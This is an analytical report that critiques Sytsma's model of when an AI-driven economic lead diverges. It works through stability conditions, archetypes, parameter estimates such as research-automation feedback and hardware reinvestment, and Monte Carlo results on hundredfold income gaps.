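| Case | Capital | Hardware | The lead widens if | Effect of slow capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fast | Ample | βρ > λxλz | – |
| 2 | Fast | Scarce | βμ > λx(λh + μ) | – |
| 3 | Slow | Ample | βρ > λxλz | Income lags behind |
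| 4 | Slow | Scarce | βμ > λx(λh + μ) | Every gap moves more slowly |

In Case 3, technology and deployment affect capital, but capital affects neither of them. Slow capital adds a third eigenvalue, −δ(1 − α), which is −0.07 if capital wears out at 10% a year and its share of income is 0.3. This eigenvalue is always negative, and adding it doesn't change the other two. So if technology and deployment are diverging, they keep diverging however slowly investors respond.

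Slow capital holds back the leader's income. Suppose the technology and deployment gaps grow at 0.14 a year. With the figures above, the capital gap settles at about a third of its size under fast adjustment, and the income gap at about 80% of its size. The leader's income then runs roughly a year and a half behind where it would be with fast capital, and this delay does not grow. A follower could use the time to change the coefficients, but it would gain nothing more by waiting.

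In Case 4, income pays for hardware, so capital becomes part of the loop. Sytsma writes that stability no longer has a simple interpretation here, and the appendix states it as a set of conditions on a cubic equation. One of those conditions reduces exactly to the inequality for Case 2, and if λx is negative, the others follow from it. The two cases share a dividing line because the gaps neither grow nor shrink there, which gives capital unlimited time to adjust. Even capital that adjusts slowly then reaches the level it would have reached by adjusting quickly.

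Away from the line, slow capital does change how fast the gap grows or shrinks. In the example with β at 0.9 and μ at 0.1, slow capital with 10% depreciation lowers the dominant eigenvalue when hardware is scarce from +0.15 to +0.11, so the gap doubles in six years instead of four and a half. A shrinking gap also closes more slowly, which is bad for the follower.

Burtsev finds something similar for delays. In his model, an improvement in AI takes time to produce a better successor. The length of the delay affects how fast a self-amplifying process grows, but not whether it is self-amplifying. Sytsma's equations have no such delays. If deployment took a year to improve technology, and technology took a year to widen deployment, the eigenvalue in the flywheel example would fall from +0.70 to about +0.40 but remain positive.

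### Four archetypes worked by hand

Sytsma refers to five archetypes to illustrate the model, but the table that defines them lists only four. In the scaling wall, AI progress stalls and leads decay quickly. The stable gap has moderate decay and feedback. The development flywheel combines fast decay with very strong links between deployment and technology, and the intelligence explosion has a positive λx. The coefficients below are Sytsma's. The eigenvalues and the last row are original calculations from those coefficients, assuming fast capital.

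| | Scaling wall | Stable gap | Development flywheel | Intelligence explosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λx | −0.25 | −0.15 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| λz and λh | −0.25 | −0.15 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| β | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| ρ | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| μ | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| τ | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| **Dominant eigenvalue, ample hardware** | −0.18 | +0.13 | +0.70 | +0.14 |
| **Dominant eigenvalue, scarce hardware** | −0.22 | −0.02 | +0.15 | +0.20 |
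| **Hardware in the long run** | Scarce | Scarce | Scarce | Ample |

For the stable gap archetype with scarce hardware, the trace is −0.15 − 0.15 + 0.05 = −0.25. The determinant is (−0.15 × −0.10) − (0.2 × 0.05) = 0.005. The formula gives ½ × (−0.25 + √(0.0625 − 0.02)), or about −0.022, which corresponds to a half-life of 32 years. With ample hardware, the same archetype diverges.

Which of an archetype's two eigenvalues applies depends on the gaps themselves, because they determine whether hardware is scarce. In the flywheel archetype, if hardware were ample, the technology and deployment gaps would be equal and would grow at 0.70 a year. The hardware gap erodes at 0.20 a year, so to keep up it would need to gain 0.90 a year for each unit of deployment gap, but income supplies only 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. Hardware therefore becomes scarce, and this happens almost at once because Sytsma gives all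 three gaps the same head start. The +0.70 rate is temporary at most, and the long-run rate is +0.15.

The reverse happens in the intelligence explosion. Its rate of +0.20 holds only while hardware is scarce, but at that rate the hardware gap would outgrow the intended deployment gap and end the scarcity, so the rate settles at +0.14. This is why Sytsma's simulated flywheel produces an income gap comparable to the intelligence explosion's, even though the flywheel's eigenvalue is +0.70 when hardware is ample.

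It also suggests that the flywheel archetype is misnamed. Once hardware is scarce, the growth rate depends on β, μ, λx and λh, the coefficients of the hardware-reinvestment loop. Cutting ρ from 0.9 to 0.4 would more than halve one of the flywheel's two links but leave the long-run rate unchanged at +0.15. A leader in this position gains more from extra hardware than from making its AI easier to adopt.

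The table above leaves out one quantity from Sytsma's table of archetypes, the number of workers each AI system is worth (η). It is 10 in the intelligence explosion and 1 in the other archetypes. η affects how many systems a given deployment gap represents, but it appears in none of the tests. So more productive AI does not make a lead diverge in this model unless it also strengthens one of the feedbacks.

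### The sign gives the regime and the size gives the timescale

Eigenvalues of −0.02 and +0.02 put a lead in different regimes, but the two may look much alike for twenty years, and a fading lead can be larger than a widening one for a whole generation. Suppose the stable-gap archetype, with scarce hardware, has reached an income ratio of 2. The lead is convergent, but the ratio is still about 1.6 after twenty years and 1.3 after forty. Sytsma reports that the divergent simulations that did not reach a hundredfold income gap had an average income ratio of only 1.3 at year twenty.

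The stable gap is also close to the line between convergence and divergence. If β and μ are each 20% higher, its eigenvalue changes from −0.022 to about +0.004. The lead then grows, but so slowly that a ratio of 2 reaches only 2.1 after twenty years. Sytsma tested the archetypes by changing key coefficients by 20% in either direction and found the same broad outcome in at least 80 of 81 runs for each archetype. However, one of those outcomes, "hardware-constrained persistence", is broad enough to include both slow convergence and slow divergence. The test therefore supports the general shape of the paths but provides little evidence about the sign of an eigenvalue so near zero.

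Burtsev points out that a process that has just become self-amplifying may look like ordinary progress, because the dominant rate in his model passes smoothly through zero as the feedback strengthens. Fast progress doesn't show that the process has crossed this threshold, since greater research effort speeds up both the feedback and the forces that resist it. Sytsma's tests likewise don't depend on the overall speed, because doubling every coefficient doubles the eigenvalues without changing their signs.

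Divergence that is slow at first can become very fast, because the gap is the logarithm of the income ratio and the ratio is squared each time the gap doubles. In the flywheel archetype with scarce hardware and fast capital, the gap doubles every four and a half years, so a ratio of 1.2 becomes 1.4, then 2.1, 4.3, 18 and, after about 22 years, 340. The ratio is multiplied by a larger factor in each period, whereas in ordinary exponential growth the factor stays the same. When the gap is shrinking, the ratio falls to its square root every half-life, so a lead of 100 to 1 falls to 10 to 1 after one half-life and about 3 to 1 after two.

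The starting gap also affects how quickly the gap changes, but not whether it grows or shrinks. At +0.15 a year, a ratio of 1.5 takes about 16 years to reach 100, and a ratio of 1.1 takes about 25. The smaller initial lead gives the follower nine more years in this case, but the leader still pulls away unless something else changes.

### Explosive progress need not widen a gap

Much of the related research tests whether AI progress accelerates, not whether one competitor pulls away. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues derive a condition for faster-than-exponential growth when research in one sector raises productivity in others. The exchange of ideas can speed up everyone's progress while closing the gaps between competitors, so a condition of this kind is not a test for a decisive economic advantage.

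Burtsev's model of several research organisations makes the difference clear. He finds that the whole group can become self-amplifying even if no member would be on its own, because each one's improvements help the others. Consider two identical organisations, ignore delays, and suppose that the feedback from each organisation's own work has a strength of 0.7 and the feedback from the other's work 0.6, on a scale where 1 is the threshold. An improvement that both share has a combined strength of 1.3, so their progress accelerates. For a difference between them, what the follower receives from the leader counts against the gap, and the strength is 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1. The gap shrinks quickly during an explosion in capability. (The two-organisation example is an original calculation from his equations.)

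Sytsma calls an intelligence explosion sufficient for a decisive economic advantage. That is true in the model, where the term means a λx that is positive even after diffusion. AI rapidly improving AI, the more common meaning of the term, is not sufficient.

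## Estimate how strong each feedback is

The tests for divergence are only as reliable as the estimates of their coefficients. Sytsma gives a range for each coefficient. Some ranges are based on national accounts and others on the history of older technologies, but Sytsma calls the parameters specific to AGI "fundamentally speculative". Evidence from 2025 and 2026 helps with a few of them. Two of the ranges have a more basic problem, because each is based on a figure that measures something other than the coefficient.

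### The upper bound on frontier feedback

The technology coefficient λx ranges from −0.30 to +0.50. A positive value means that frontier feedback outweighs diffusion. This has no historical precedent, so Sytsma takes the upper bound from work by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson. Their *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) argues that automated AI research could overcome diminishing returns and speed up progress considerably.

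The calculation starts from the recent pace of AI software, which doubles effective computing power about every six months. A given set of chips then achieves what twice as many chips achieved half a year earlier. In logarithms this is growth of about 1.4 a year. Automated research might make it three to six times as fast. Sytsma takes a factor of four, so a leader that alone has automated its research gains an extra 3 × 1.4 a year. Sytsma then assumes that half of all software progress counts towards the quality of technology across the economy, and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader after imitation:

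0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4 ≈ 0.53

Sytsma rounds this down to 0.5. The half has some support, since Hernandez and Brown, whom Sytsma cites, attribute roughly 40 to 60% of the improvement in frontier AI to better algorithms. There is no support for the assumption that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader. The bound would be 0.21 if that share were a tenth, and 1.05 if it were half.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) explains that Eth and Davidson's earlier paper focused more on the returns to software research, which determine whether progress keeps accelerating, than on the size of the initial speed-up. The later paper models the initial speed-up in more detail.

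### A steady advantage is not a feedback

The more serious objection to the figure of 0.53 is this report's own, not Sytsma's. The calculation compares a leader that has automated its research with a follower that has not, and the result is the difference between their growth rates. That difference belongs in the technology equation as a steady addition to the gap, like the head-start term φ, not as the coefficient λx, which is the extra growth that each additional unit of gap produces. The mistake is easy to miss because the gap is a logarithm and has no units, so both quantities are rates per year.

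It makes a great difference to the outcome. If diffusion has a strength of −0.15 and the leader enjoys the calculated advantage (0.525 before rounding) every year, then

change in Δx per year = 0.525 − 0.15 × Δx

The gap stops growing when the two terms cancel, at 0.525 ÷ 0.15 = 3.5, or a technology ratio of about 33. Starting from parity, the ratio reaches about 28 after twenty years. If λx itself is 0.5, a ratio that starts at 1.5 passes 33 in a little over four years and keeps accelerating.

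Subtracting diffusion here may count it twice, since Sytsma's factor of a quarter already allows for some of it. Without the subtraction, the gap would grow by 0.525 every year while only the leader had automated its research, which would be a very large advantage. If the follower automated its own research after two years, the ratio would stop growing at about 2.9, and diffusion could begin to reduce it.

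Calculating λx from a growth difference also requires the size of the technology gap that produces it. If the fourfold speed-up came with a technology ratio of 2.7, which is a gap of 1, λx would indeed be 0.53. If it took a ratio of 20, λx would be about 0.18. Sytsma's derivation doesn't specify the gap, so the upper bound could be too high or too low, and Eth and Davidson's estimates do not show which.

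### Does AI already speed up AI research?

Cunningham and colleagues come closer to the right quantity by estimating how the pace of progress responds to capability. They calibrate a loop with three links, and progress accelerates by itself only if the strengths of the links multiply to more than one.

The return to research is the ratio of growth in algorithmic efficiency to growth in research effort. Efficiency, meaning how little computing a given result requires, has roughly tripled each year, and so have research staff and the computing available for experiments. The return is therefore about 1. The next link runs from efficiency to capability, measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. A 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds about 6.5 points. The last link is how much one more point increases research effort.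 For the product of the three links to exceed one, each point must increase research effort by more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than its predecessor, Opus 4.7. For the whole loop to have a strength of 1, switching to the newer model would have to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive. The actual gain seems to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit to engineers from AI. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain, or about 9% per point. That gives the loop a strength of a little under 0.6. The gain over those 16 points would have had to be roughly elevenfold for the strength to reach 1.

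This threshold bears directly on λx. If two economies put equal effort into research and copy nothing from each other, the leader grows faster only if progress speeds up as technology improves. Cunningham and colleagues test this condition but do not connect it to λx. At a strength of 0.6, the follower gains on the leader even without copying, because the leader has already made the easier improvements. Diffusion lowers λx further, so on this estimate frontier feedback is far from strong enough to make λx positive today.

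That conclusion is fragile because the estimates behind it could be off in either direction. Anthropic's engineers probably overstate their gain, and because research also needs computing power, a fourfold gain in people's output produces less than a fourfold gain in research. But Anson Ho of Epoch AI, in an estimate listed by Cunningham and colleagues, puts the improvement in efficiency across the whole development process at tenfold a year. That would raise the return to research to about 2 and lower the threshold to about 7%, which the same survey answer would exceed.

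An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If half of the fourfold gain (a doubling) came with the last four points, each of those points came with a 17% gain. Two of the authors describe the calibration as "very loose" in *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), a note from METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI systems. They consider the link from capability to algorithmic progress the most uncertain, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

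#### What the laboratories report

Most of the other evidence comes from AI companies. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the code each engineer adds per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. When choosing how to proceed with research, the company's Mythos Preview model did better than human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for models released in 2025. In a broader METR survey, technical workers estimated their own gains at 1.4 to 2 times. All of these figures are rising, but the amount of code can grow eightfold without the number of useful ideas growing as much.

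Spending has risen even faster. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's use of coding agents grew from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 a day in late August. Cunningham and colleagues interpret such figures by assuming that a laboratory spends its budget efficiently, so that the share spent on running AI researchers reflects how much they contribute. Earlier work on the trade-off between training and running models implies that one more ECI point is equivalent to having 15 to 30% more AI researchers. Multiplying this percentage by the budget share gives the effect of one point on research effort. For that effect to reach 15%, laboratories would have to spend at least half of their research budgets on running AI (an original calculation from these figures). No laboratory publishes the share. OpenAI has reported only that the part of its research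 computing used for internal coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months.

Independent trials have been less impressive. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* describes a test based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Over 82 steps, contributors had made training 33 times faster, and each 1% gain took roughly 16 hours of human work. METR gave six AI models an advanced version from March 2026 and up to $10,000 each, but they made little further improvement.

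*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to a robot that helps pick apples but takes only the low-hanging ones. If the comparison is accurate, AI gives its owner a one-time gain in efficiency and then slows down. That gain would enlarge the leader's head start without raising λx.

A shortage of computing power for experiments could also break the loop. Epoch AI estimates that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work that did not directly produce a released model. If AI researchers need more experiments to make use of their ideas, adding researchers alone will achieve little. Eth and Davidson reply, in a summary of their paper, that better algorithms have historically reduced the computing power needed for experiments and training runs, so the same stock of chips may support more and more of them. Whitfill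 and Wu tried to estimate how well research labour can replace computing power, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive.

The model also depends on progress in technology that the whole economy uses. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration in narrow abilities is more likely in the near term. AI might become much better at improving algorithms, writing software and doing mathematics, where answers are easy to check, but improve slowly elsewhere. Sytsma's calculation counts half of software progress towards economy-wide technology, and such uneven improvement would lower that share.

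### Learning from use

The coefficient β, which measures how much deployment improves technology, ranges from 0 to 1. Sytsma chose this range to cover everything from no learning to dominant learning, not because any study suggested it. Even a value in the middle of the range assumes a large effect. If β is 0.5 and the leader deploys twice as much AI as the follower, that difference alone improves the leader's technology by an extra 41% every year, before accounting for diffusion.

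Widespread use can strengthen a company's position with or without improving its technology. *The Task Frontier Race* (2026), a theoretical paper, distinguishes the two cases. It classifies tasks by how many sequential steps they require and how much error they tolerate. Usage data creates a lasting technological advantage only if it helps overcome whatever limits AI on valuable tasks. Otherwise, a larger user base mainly shifts profits from one firm to another.

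Such records should be most informative in forgiving work. When a coding agent makes an error, a test reveals it and the agent tries again, leaving a record of both the error and the correction. A mistake in medicine may stay hidden or do permanent harm, and the law may prevent the developer from using the record. But the paper also predicts that cheap imitators will catch up fastest in forgiving work, because tools, retries and distillation compensate for a weaker model. Strong learning and fast diffusion would then tend to occur together, whereas Sytsma's simulations draw them independently. The exception is work that is both long and unforgiving, such as drug discovery, where the paper predicts that a leader's better model, tools and usage data will reinforce one another.

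The paper doesn't estimate any of these effects, but its treatment of data suggests a way to estimate them. A firm's stock of usage data grows with the tasks it serves, and a fixed fraction of the stock goes out of date each year. A leader with twice the follower's usage eventually has twice the data, and the ratio then stops rising. Here β is the percentage improvement in technology from 1% more data, multiplied by the rate at which data goes out of date (an original derivation). Suppose ten times as much data makes the technology twice as good, and data goes out of date at a rate of 0.5 a year. Then β is 0.15, and twice the usage eventually yields technology that is 23% better. For β to be 1, technology would have to improve in full proportion to data, and data would have to go out of date at a rate of 1 a year.

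Evidence that data is valuable in general does not show how much a leader gains from having more users. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. But much of that progress comes from filtering existing text, which is probably a one-time gain, and from practice environments that developers build themselves. If AI can help design these environments, both leaders and followers may be able to get good training material without millions of users.

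The strength of the reverse link, ρ, from better technology to wider deployment, is also given a range of 0 to 1 that isn't based on data. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten said that AI had made no difference to productivity or employment at their firms over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. AI improved greatly in the three years before the survey, so productive use appears to have responded slowly. A technology that could replace workers outright might spread quite differently.

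### How much income turns into hardware

Sytsma sets a range of 0.003 to 0.1 for the reinvestment coefficient μ, based on spending as a share of gross domestic product (GDP). Global spending on cloud infrastructure was $102.6 billion in the third quarter of 2025, or about $410 billion a year, which is 0.4% of a world GDP of roughly $100 trillion. Sytsma sets the lower bound slightly below this, at 0.3%. The upper bound of 10% represents mobilisation on a wartime scale. Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that AI investment would reach $1 trillion a year by 2027, which would be only 1% of world GDP.

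These shares measure how much economies spend, but μ is supposed to measure how strongly the hardware gap responds to the income gap. One of Sytsma's footnotes uses μ to convert the income gap into growth of the hardware gap, while another uses it as the fraction of income that the leader spends on hardware.

A simple case shows the difference. Suppose both economies spend 1% of their income on AI hardware and the leader's income is twice the follower's. The leader buys twice as much hardware each year and, once the old equipment has worn out, owns twice as much. If both spent 10%, each would own ten times as much hardware, but the ratio would still be two.

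The correct coefficient follows from Sytsma's own equation for ordinary capital, although Sytsma does not apply it to hardware and the result is original. If hardware wears out at a rate δh and both economies spend the same fixed share of income on it, then

change in Δh per year = δh × (Δy − Δh)

Comparing this with the hardware equation shows that μ = δh and λh = −δh, so μ = −λh. The same number therefore sets how fast income builds up a hardware lead and how fast the lead fades without it. Cunningham and colleagues make a similar assumption about computing power and data, whose accumulation rises one-for-one with output. Sytsma's range for λh, −0.37 to −0.10, would put μ between 0.10 and 0.37, which overlaps with Sytsma's own range for μ only at 0.1.

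This changes the result when hardware is scarce and capital is fast. The test for that case is βμ > λx(λh + μ), and when μ equals −λh the right-hand side is zero, so any positive β produces divergence. Twice the hardware supports twice the income, which pays for twice the hardware, so the lead maintains itself even without learning, and any learning makes it grow. In the running example, where β is 0.2 and λx is −0.14, raising μ from 0.05 to 0.2 changes the dominant eigenvalue from −0.04 to +0.14, so a lead that would have faded instead doubles in about five years. Slow capital would delay the divergence but not prevent it.

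The derivation follows Sytsma in assuming that spending only replaces worn-out equipment. In reality, the world's AI computing capacity increases about 3.3-fold each year, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues use. At that rate, most of the hardware in use is very new, so its distribution closely follows current spending. The coefficients μ and −λh would still be equal, but both would exceed 1, so divergence would be faster.

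Two of the assumptions behind this result are too favourable to the leader. One is that doubling the hardware doubles income, which is true only if AI does nearly all the work, because money buys AI systems while people still supply the rest of the labour. If AI supplies half of an economy's effective labour, the lead widens only when β exceeds the strength of diffusion, which might be 0.15. If AI supplies 90%, a β of about 0.02 is enough at that strength of diffusion.

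The other assumption is that the follower does not increase its efforts when it falls behind. Suppose instead that it spends a rising share of its income on hardware, which closes the gap by an extra 0.1 a year. If μ is 0.2 and diffusion is −0.15, β would then have to exceed 0.075.

Income does not automatically turn into hardware either. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies get most of the money they spend from outside investors, who respond to expected profits. Current income may therefore explain little of the building boom, and a loss of investor confidence could stop the boom while the leader was still ahead. Local opposition can also stop construction, and in the United States it led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

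The upper bound on λx may exaggerate frontier feedback because it treats a constant advantage as if it compounded, and the range for μ makes reinvestment too weak. Sytsma's simulations may therefore attribute too many extreme leads to AI that improves itself and too few to buying hardware.

### How fast the follower catches up

For diffusion, Sytsma starts from Bosworth and Jobome's estimates, based on patent renewals, that technical knowledge becomes obsolete at about 15% a year. A λx of −0.15 halves the gap in about four and a half years, and the lower bound of −0.30 halves it in a little over two. Patent owners stop paying renewal fees when an invention is no longer worth protecting, which may be because competitors have caught up or because the owner has invented something better. In the second case, the follower is no closer than before.

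AI may spread faster than the lower bound allows. A follower that progresses only by copying, and closes the gap at a rate of 0.30 a year, ends up about 3.3 years behind a steadily advancing leader. If the lag is much shorter, such as months between American and Chinese models, then either AI is spreading faster or the follower is making much of its own progress.

The range for deployment, −0.36 to −0.09, comes from smartphone use in the United States, which rose from 10 to 50% in about four years. This shows how quickly one country adopted a product, not how quickly a second country catches up with the first. Suppose two countries follow the same S-shaped path two years apart. The gap between them shrinks by about 10% a year while the leader goes from 10 to 50%, and by about 33% a year while the leader goes from 50 to 90%. Both rates fall within Sytsma's range, but a constant coefficient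 cannot represent both.

Convergence speeds up later only because the leader runs out of people without smartphones. Sytsma measures deployment by the number of AI systems per person, which has no obvious limit. If the leader's market never fills up, λz should be nearer to zero, and the flywheel test becomes easier to pass.

The range for hardware, −0.37 to −0.10, comes from construction times, which are 2.5 to 6.5 years for a chip factory and 1.25 to 5.5 years for a data centre. It implies that a hardware lead halves in about two to seven years, which treats the time needed to build a plant as the time needed to halve the gap. But the leader is building too, and if both economies expand at the same rate with the same delays, the ratio between them stays constant. Construction times set a minimum delay for a follower that decides to build more than the leader, but they do not show whether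 a follower will make that decision.

### Measured, extrapolated or guessed

Capital's share of income and the depreciation rate have the best data, but neither affects whether a lead widens. Capital's share has stayed close to 0.30–0.35 in rich countries for decades. Depreciation averages 7 to 12% a year across buildings, which lose 2 to 4% of their value annually, and equipment, which loses 12 to 20%.

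Sytsma's maximum for η, the productivity of an AI system relative to a worker, is 16. An AI system can run for all 168 hours of the week, about four times a 40-hour working week, and Sytsma guesses that it might be up to four times as efficient in each hour.

| Parameter | Sytsma's range | Basis | Standing | Affects whether a lead widens? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital's share of income (α) | 0.3 | National accounts | Measured | No |
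| Capital depreciation (δ) | 0.07 to 0.12 | National accounts | Measured | No |
| Technology gap (λx), lower end | −0.30 | Patent renewals | Extrapolated | Yes |
| Technology gap (λx), upper end | +0.50 | Scenario for automated AI research | Guessed | Yes |
| Deployment gap (λz) | −0.36 to −0.09 | Smartphone adoption | Extrapolated | With ample hardware |
| Hardware gap (λh) | −0.37 to −0.10 | Construction times | Extrapolated | With scarce hardware |
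| Income to hardware (μ) | 0.003 to 0.1 | Spending as a share of GDP | Lower end measured, but as a different quantity | With scarce hardware |
| Deployment to technology (β) | 0 to 1 | None | Guessed | Yes |
| Technology to deployment (ρ) | 0 to 1 | None | Guessed | With ample hardware |
| Hardware throttle (τ) | 0.1 to 0.9 | None | Guessed | No |
| Workers per AI system (η) | 1 to 16 | Hours in a week and assumed efficiency | Guessed | No |
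| Head start (φ, ξ, ψ) | 0 to 1 | None | Guessed | No |

AI companies could replace some of the guesses about frontier feedback with data, with little effort. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies publish how much they spend on running AI for research. They also propose asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, with twice the computing power, and with both. To estimate β, companies could train otherwise identical models with and without usage records and compare the results.

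## Simulate many cases and read the results

Because most of the coefficients are guesses, Sytsma uses a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws the coefficients at random thousands of times, runs the model with each set and counts the outcomes. The lead diverges in about four out of five runs, and the leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's in about half of all runs. Both results depend heavily on the ranges the coefficients are drawn from, most of all the range for λx.

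### How the simulation works

Each run starts with a random value for every coefficient except capital's share of income, which stays at 0.3. All values within a coefficient's range are equally likely, and each coefficient is drawn independently of the others. Sytsma combines four lengths of head start (3, 6, 12 and 24 months) with fast and slow capital. The published shares imply 500 runs for each of the eight combinations, or 4,000 in total.

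During the head start, the leader extends its lead in technology, deployment and hardware at yearly rates φ, ξ and ψ, each between 0 and 1. The rates then decay exponentially, and the feedbacks become the main influence on the gaps. Sytsma follows each run for 20 years, records the gaps at eight moments, and uses the stability tests to classify the run as convergent or divergent.

With all three rates at 0.5, fast capital and no feedback, a three-month head start gives the leader 1.3 times the follower's income, and a 24-month head start gives it 7.4 times the follower's income.

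### A hundredfold gap as a marker of severity

Sytsma calls a divergent run a DEA-100 if the leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's within the 20 years. If the two start with equal incomes, the leader has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower. Sytsma compares this with the 30% annual growth that economists often use to define explosive growth, although that benchmark is one economy's growth rate, not the gap between two.

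A second justification is that the follower may be unable to match the leader's spending on AI hardware. If two economies have equal populations, and the leader has 100 times the follower's income and spends 10% of it on AI hardware, the follower would need its entire income for ten years to match one year of the leader's spending. This argument is weaker at lower rates of investment. If the leader spent 0.3% of its income, the bottom of Sytsma's range, the follower could match it with 30% of its own.

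The exact threshold matters little. Sytsma reports that lowering it from 100 to 50 increases the share of runs that qualify by only about one percentage point. By the time a ratio reaches 50, it is usually rising fast. If the gap is growing at 0.2 a year, the ratio goes from 50 to 100 in about ten months. Few runs therefore end between the two values.

The 20-year horizon matters much more. In a linear model every divergent lead eventually passes 100, so nearly all divergent runs would become DEA-100s in a long enough simulation. A ten-year horizon would roughly halve the number of DEA-100s, judging by the times Sytsma reports in the companion essay.

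### What the runs produced

The table gives the results at year 20 as percentages of the 500 runs in each row, except in the last column, which gives percentages of the divergent runs only.

| Head start | Capital | Converges | Diverges but stays below 100 | Reaches 100 | Reaches 100, among divergent runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4 | 33.8 | 45.8 | 57.5 |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6 | 37.6 | 38.8 | 50.8 |
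| 6 months | Fast | 20.2 | 27.0 | 52.8 | 66.2 |
| 6 months | Slow | 22.2 | 33.0 | 44.8 | 57.6 |
| 12 months | Fast | 20.6 | 22.8 | 56.6 | 71.3 |
| 12 months | Slow | 20.0 | 34.4 | 45.6 | 57.0 |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6 | 16.4 | 62.0 | 79.1 |
| 24 months | Slow | 20.2 | 21.4 | 58.4 | 72.2 |

The share of convergent runs stays between 20.0% and 23.6%, whatever the head start. This is expected, because the head start does not appear in the stability tests. With 500 runs per row, chance alone would produce differences of this size.

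A longer head start makes extreme gaps more common. Extending it from 3 to 24 months raises the DEA-100 share from 45.8% to 62.0% with fast capital, and from 38.8% to 58.4% with slow capital. In a run with average head-start rates and fast capital, the gap must grow at about 0.15 a year to reach 100 by year 20 after a 3-month head start, but at only 0.05 after a 24-month one. These thresholds are an original estimate that ignores feedback during the head start. The longer head start therefore changes the outcome mainly for runs with growth rates between these two, because faster runs reach 100 with either head start and slower runs reach it with neither.

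Slow capital lowers the DEA-100 share by an average of about seven percentage points. It delays the leader's income, so some runs that would have passed 100 just before year 20 fall short.

### A divergent run is often not a decisive one

In 28% of all runs, the lead diverges but the income ratio stays below 100. Sytsma counts these runs as DEAs, even though the reported average income ratio is only 1.3 at year 20.

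The 1.3 figure may be a median, or the average gap in logarithms, which would correspond to a ratio of about 3.7. It cannot be an ordinary average of the ratios. If a threshold of 50 would add about one percentage point to the DEA-100 share, then about 40 of these 1,132 runs have ratios between 50 and 100. Those 40 would raise the average to about 2.7 even if all the others were at parity. Either way, the typical lead in this group is far below 100.

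A follower whose income is 77% of the leader's after twenty years still has most of the options it had at the start. Even at 27%, it may be able to recover if it has a large population or capable allies. These runs meet the mathematical condition for a DEA but may not meet the verbal definition.

A run that converges can have a much larger lead than one that diverges slowly. If all three head-start rates are at their maximum for two years and capital is fast, the leader's income is about 55 times the follower's before any feedback is counted. That lead would eventually fade, but the follower might spend many years in a far weaker position than in a slowly diverging run. The split between the 79% of runs that diverge and the 21% that converge is therefore not a split between dangerous and safe outcomes.

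### Most of the result comes from one range

Sytsma also sorts the 2,024 DEA-100 runs by what drove them. In 1,942 (96%), λx was positive, which Sytsma labels an intelligence explosion. The hardware-reinvestment loop drove 80 and the development flywheel drove 2.

These numbers partly reflect how often the simulation draws a positive λx. The range runs from −0.30 to +0.50, so about 62.5% of the draws are positive. All of these diverge by construction, because the coefficients that link the gaps are never negative and so cannot cancel the growth of the technology gap. The remaining 37.5%, or about 1,500 runs, include every convergent case. The following split is this report's own calculation from the published totals, and it is approximate because Sytsma does not report how many draws were positive.

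| Outcome at year 20 | λx negative (about 1,500 runs) | λx positive (about 2,500 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Converges | 56% | 0% |
| Diverges but stays below 100 | 38% | 22% |
| Reaches 100 | 5.5% | 78% |

Since the draws are independent, the two groups have similar values of every other coefficient, so the comparison works like a randomised experiment. It shows that λx has a large effect within these ranges. Sytsma's label probably doesn't exaggerate that effect much, even though it covers any run with a positive λx, including those in which hardware reinvestment contributed a lot. If only about 5.5% of runs with a negative λx reach 100, then probably only about 140 of the 2,500 runs with a positive λx would have reached it without frontier feedback.

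The weakness is in the values used for λx. Half of all the runs have a λx above 0.1, the value Sytsma uses for the intelligence-explosion archetype. At 0.25, the middle of the positive range, the technology gap doubles in less than three years. At 0.5, a technology gap of 0.25 at the end of a six-month head start would exceed 4,000 by year 20. Since the gap is a logarithm, the ratio would have more than 1,800 digits, yet such a run counts the same as one that barely passes 100. The upper end of the range is also the least well-founded number in the model, because its derivation treats a steady growth advantage as a feedback.

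#### The convergent share follows from the ranges

One can approximate the share of convergent runs without running the simulation (this calculation is original to this report). Under the test for scarce hardware, βμ > λx(λh + μ), about 53% of random draws from Sytsma's ranges with a negative λx converge. That is 20% of all draws, close to the simulation's 21%. The test for ample hardware gives only 5%. The simulated share is therefore roughly what one would expect if hardware usually becomes scarce, and it reflects the chosen ranges more than the behaviour of AI economies.

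If only a tenth of the research speed-up stayed with the leader, instead of a quarter, the upper end of the λx range would be 0.21. About 41% of the λx draws would then be positive, and a third of all runs would converge. If λx were never positive, more than half of all runs would converge.

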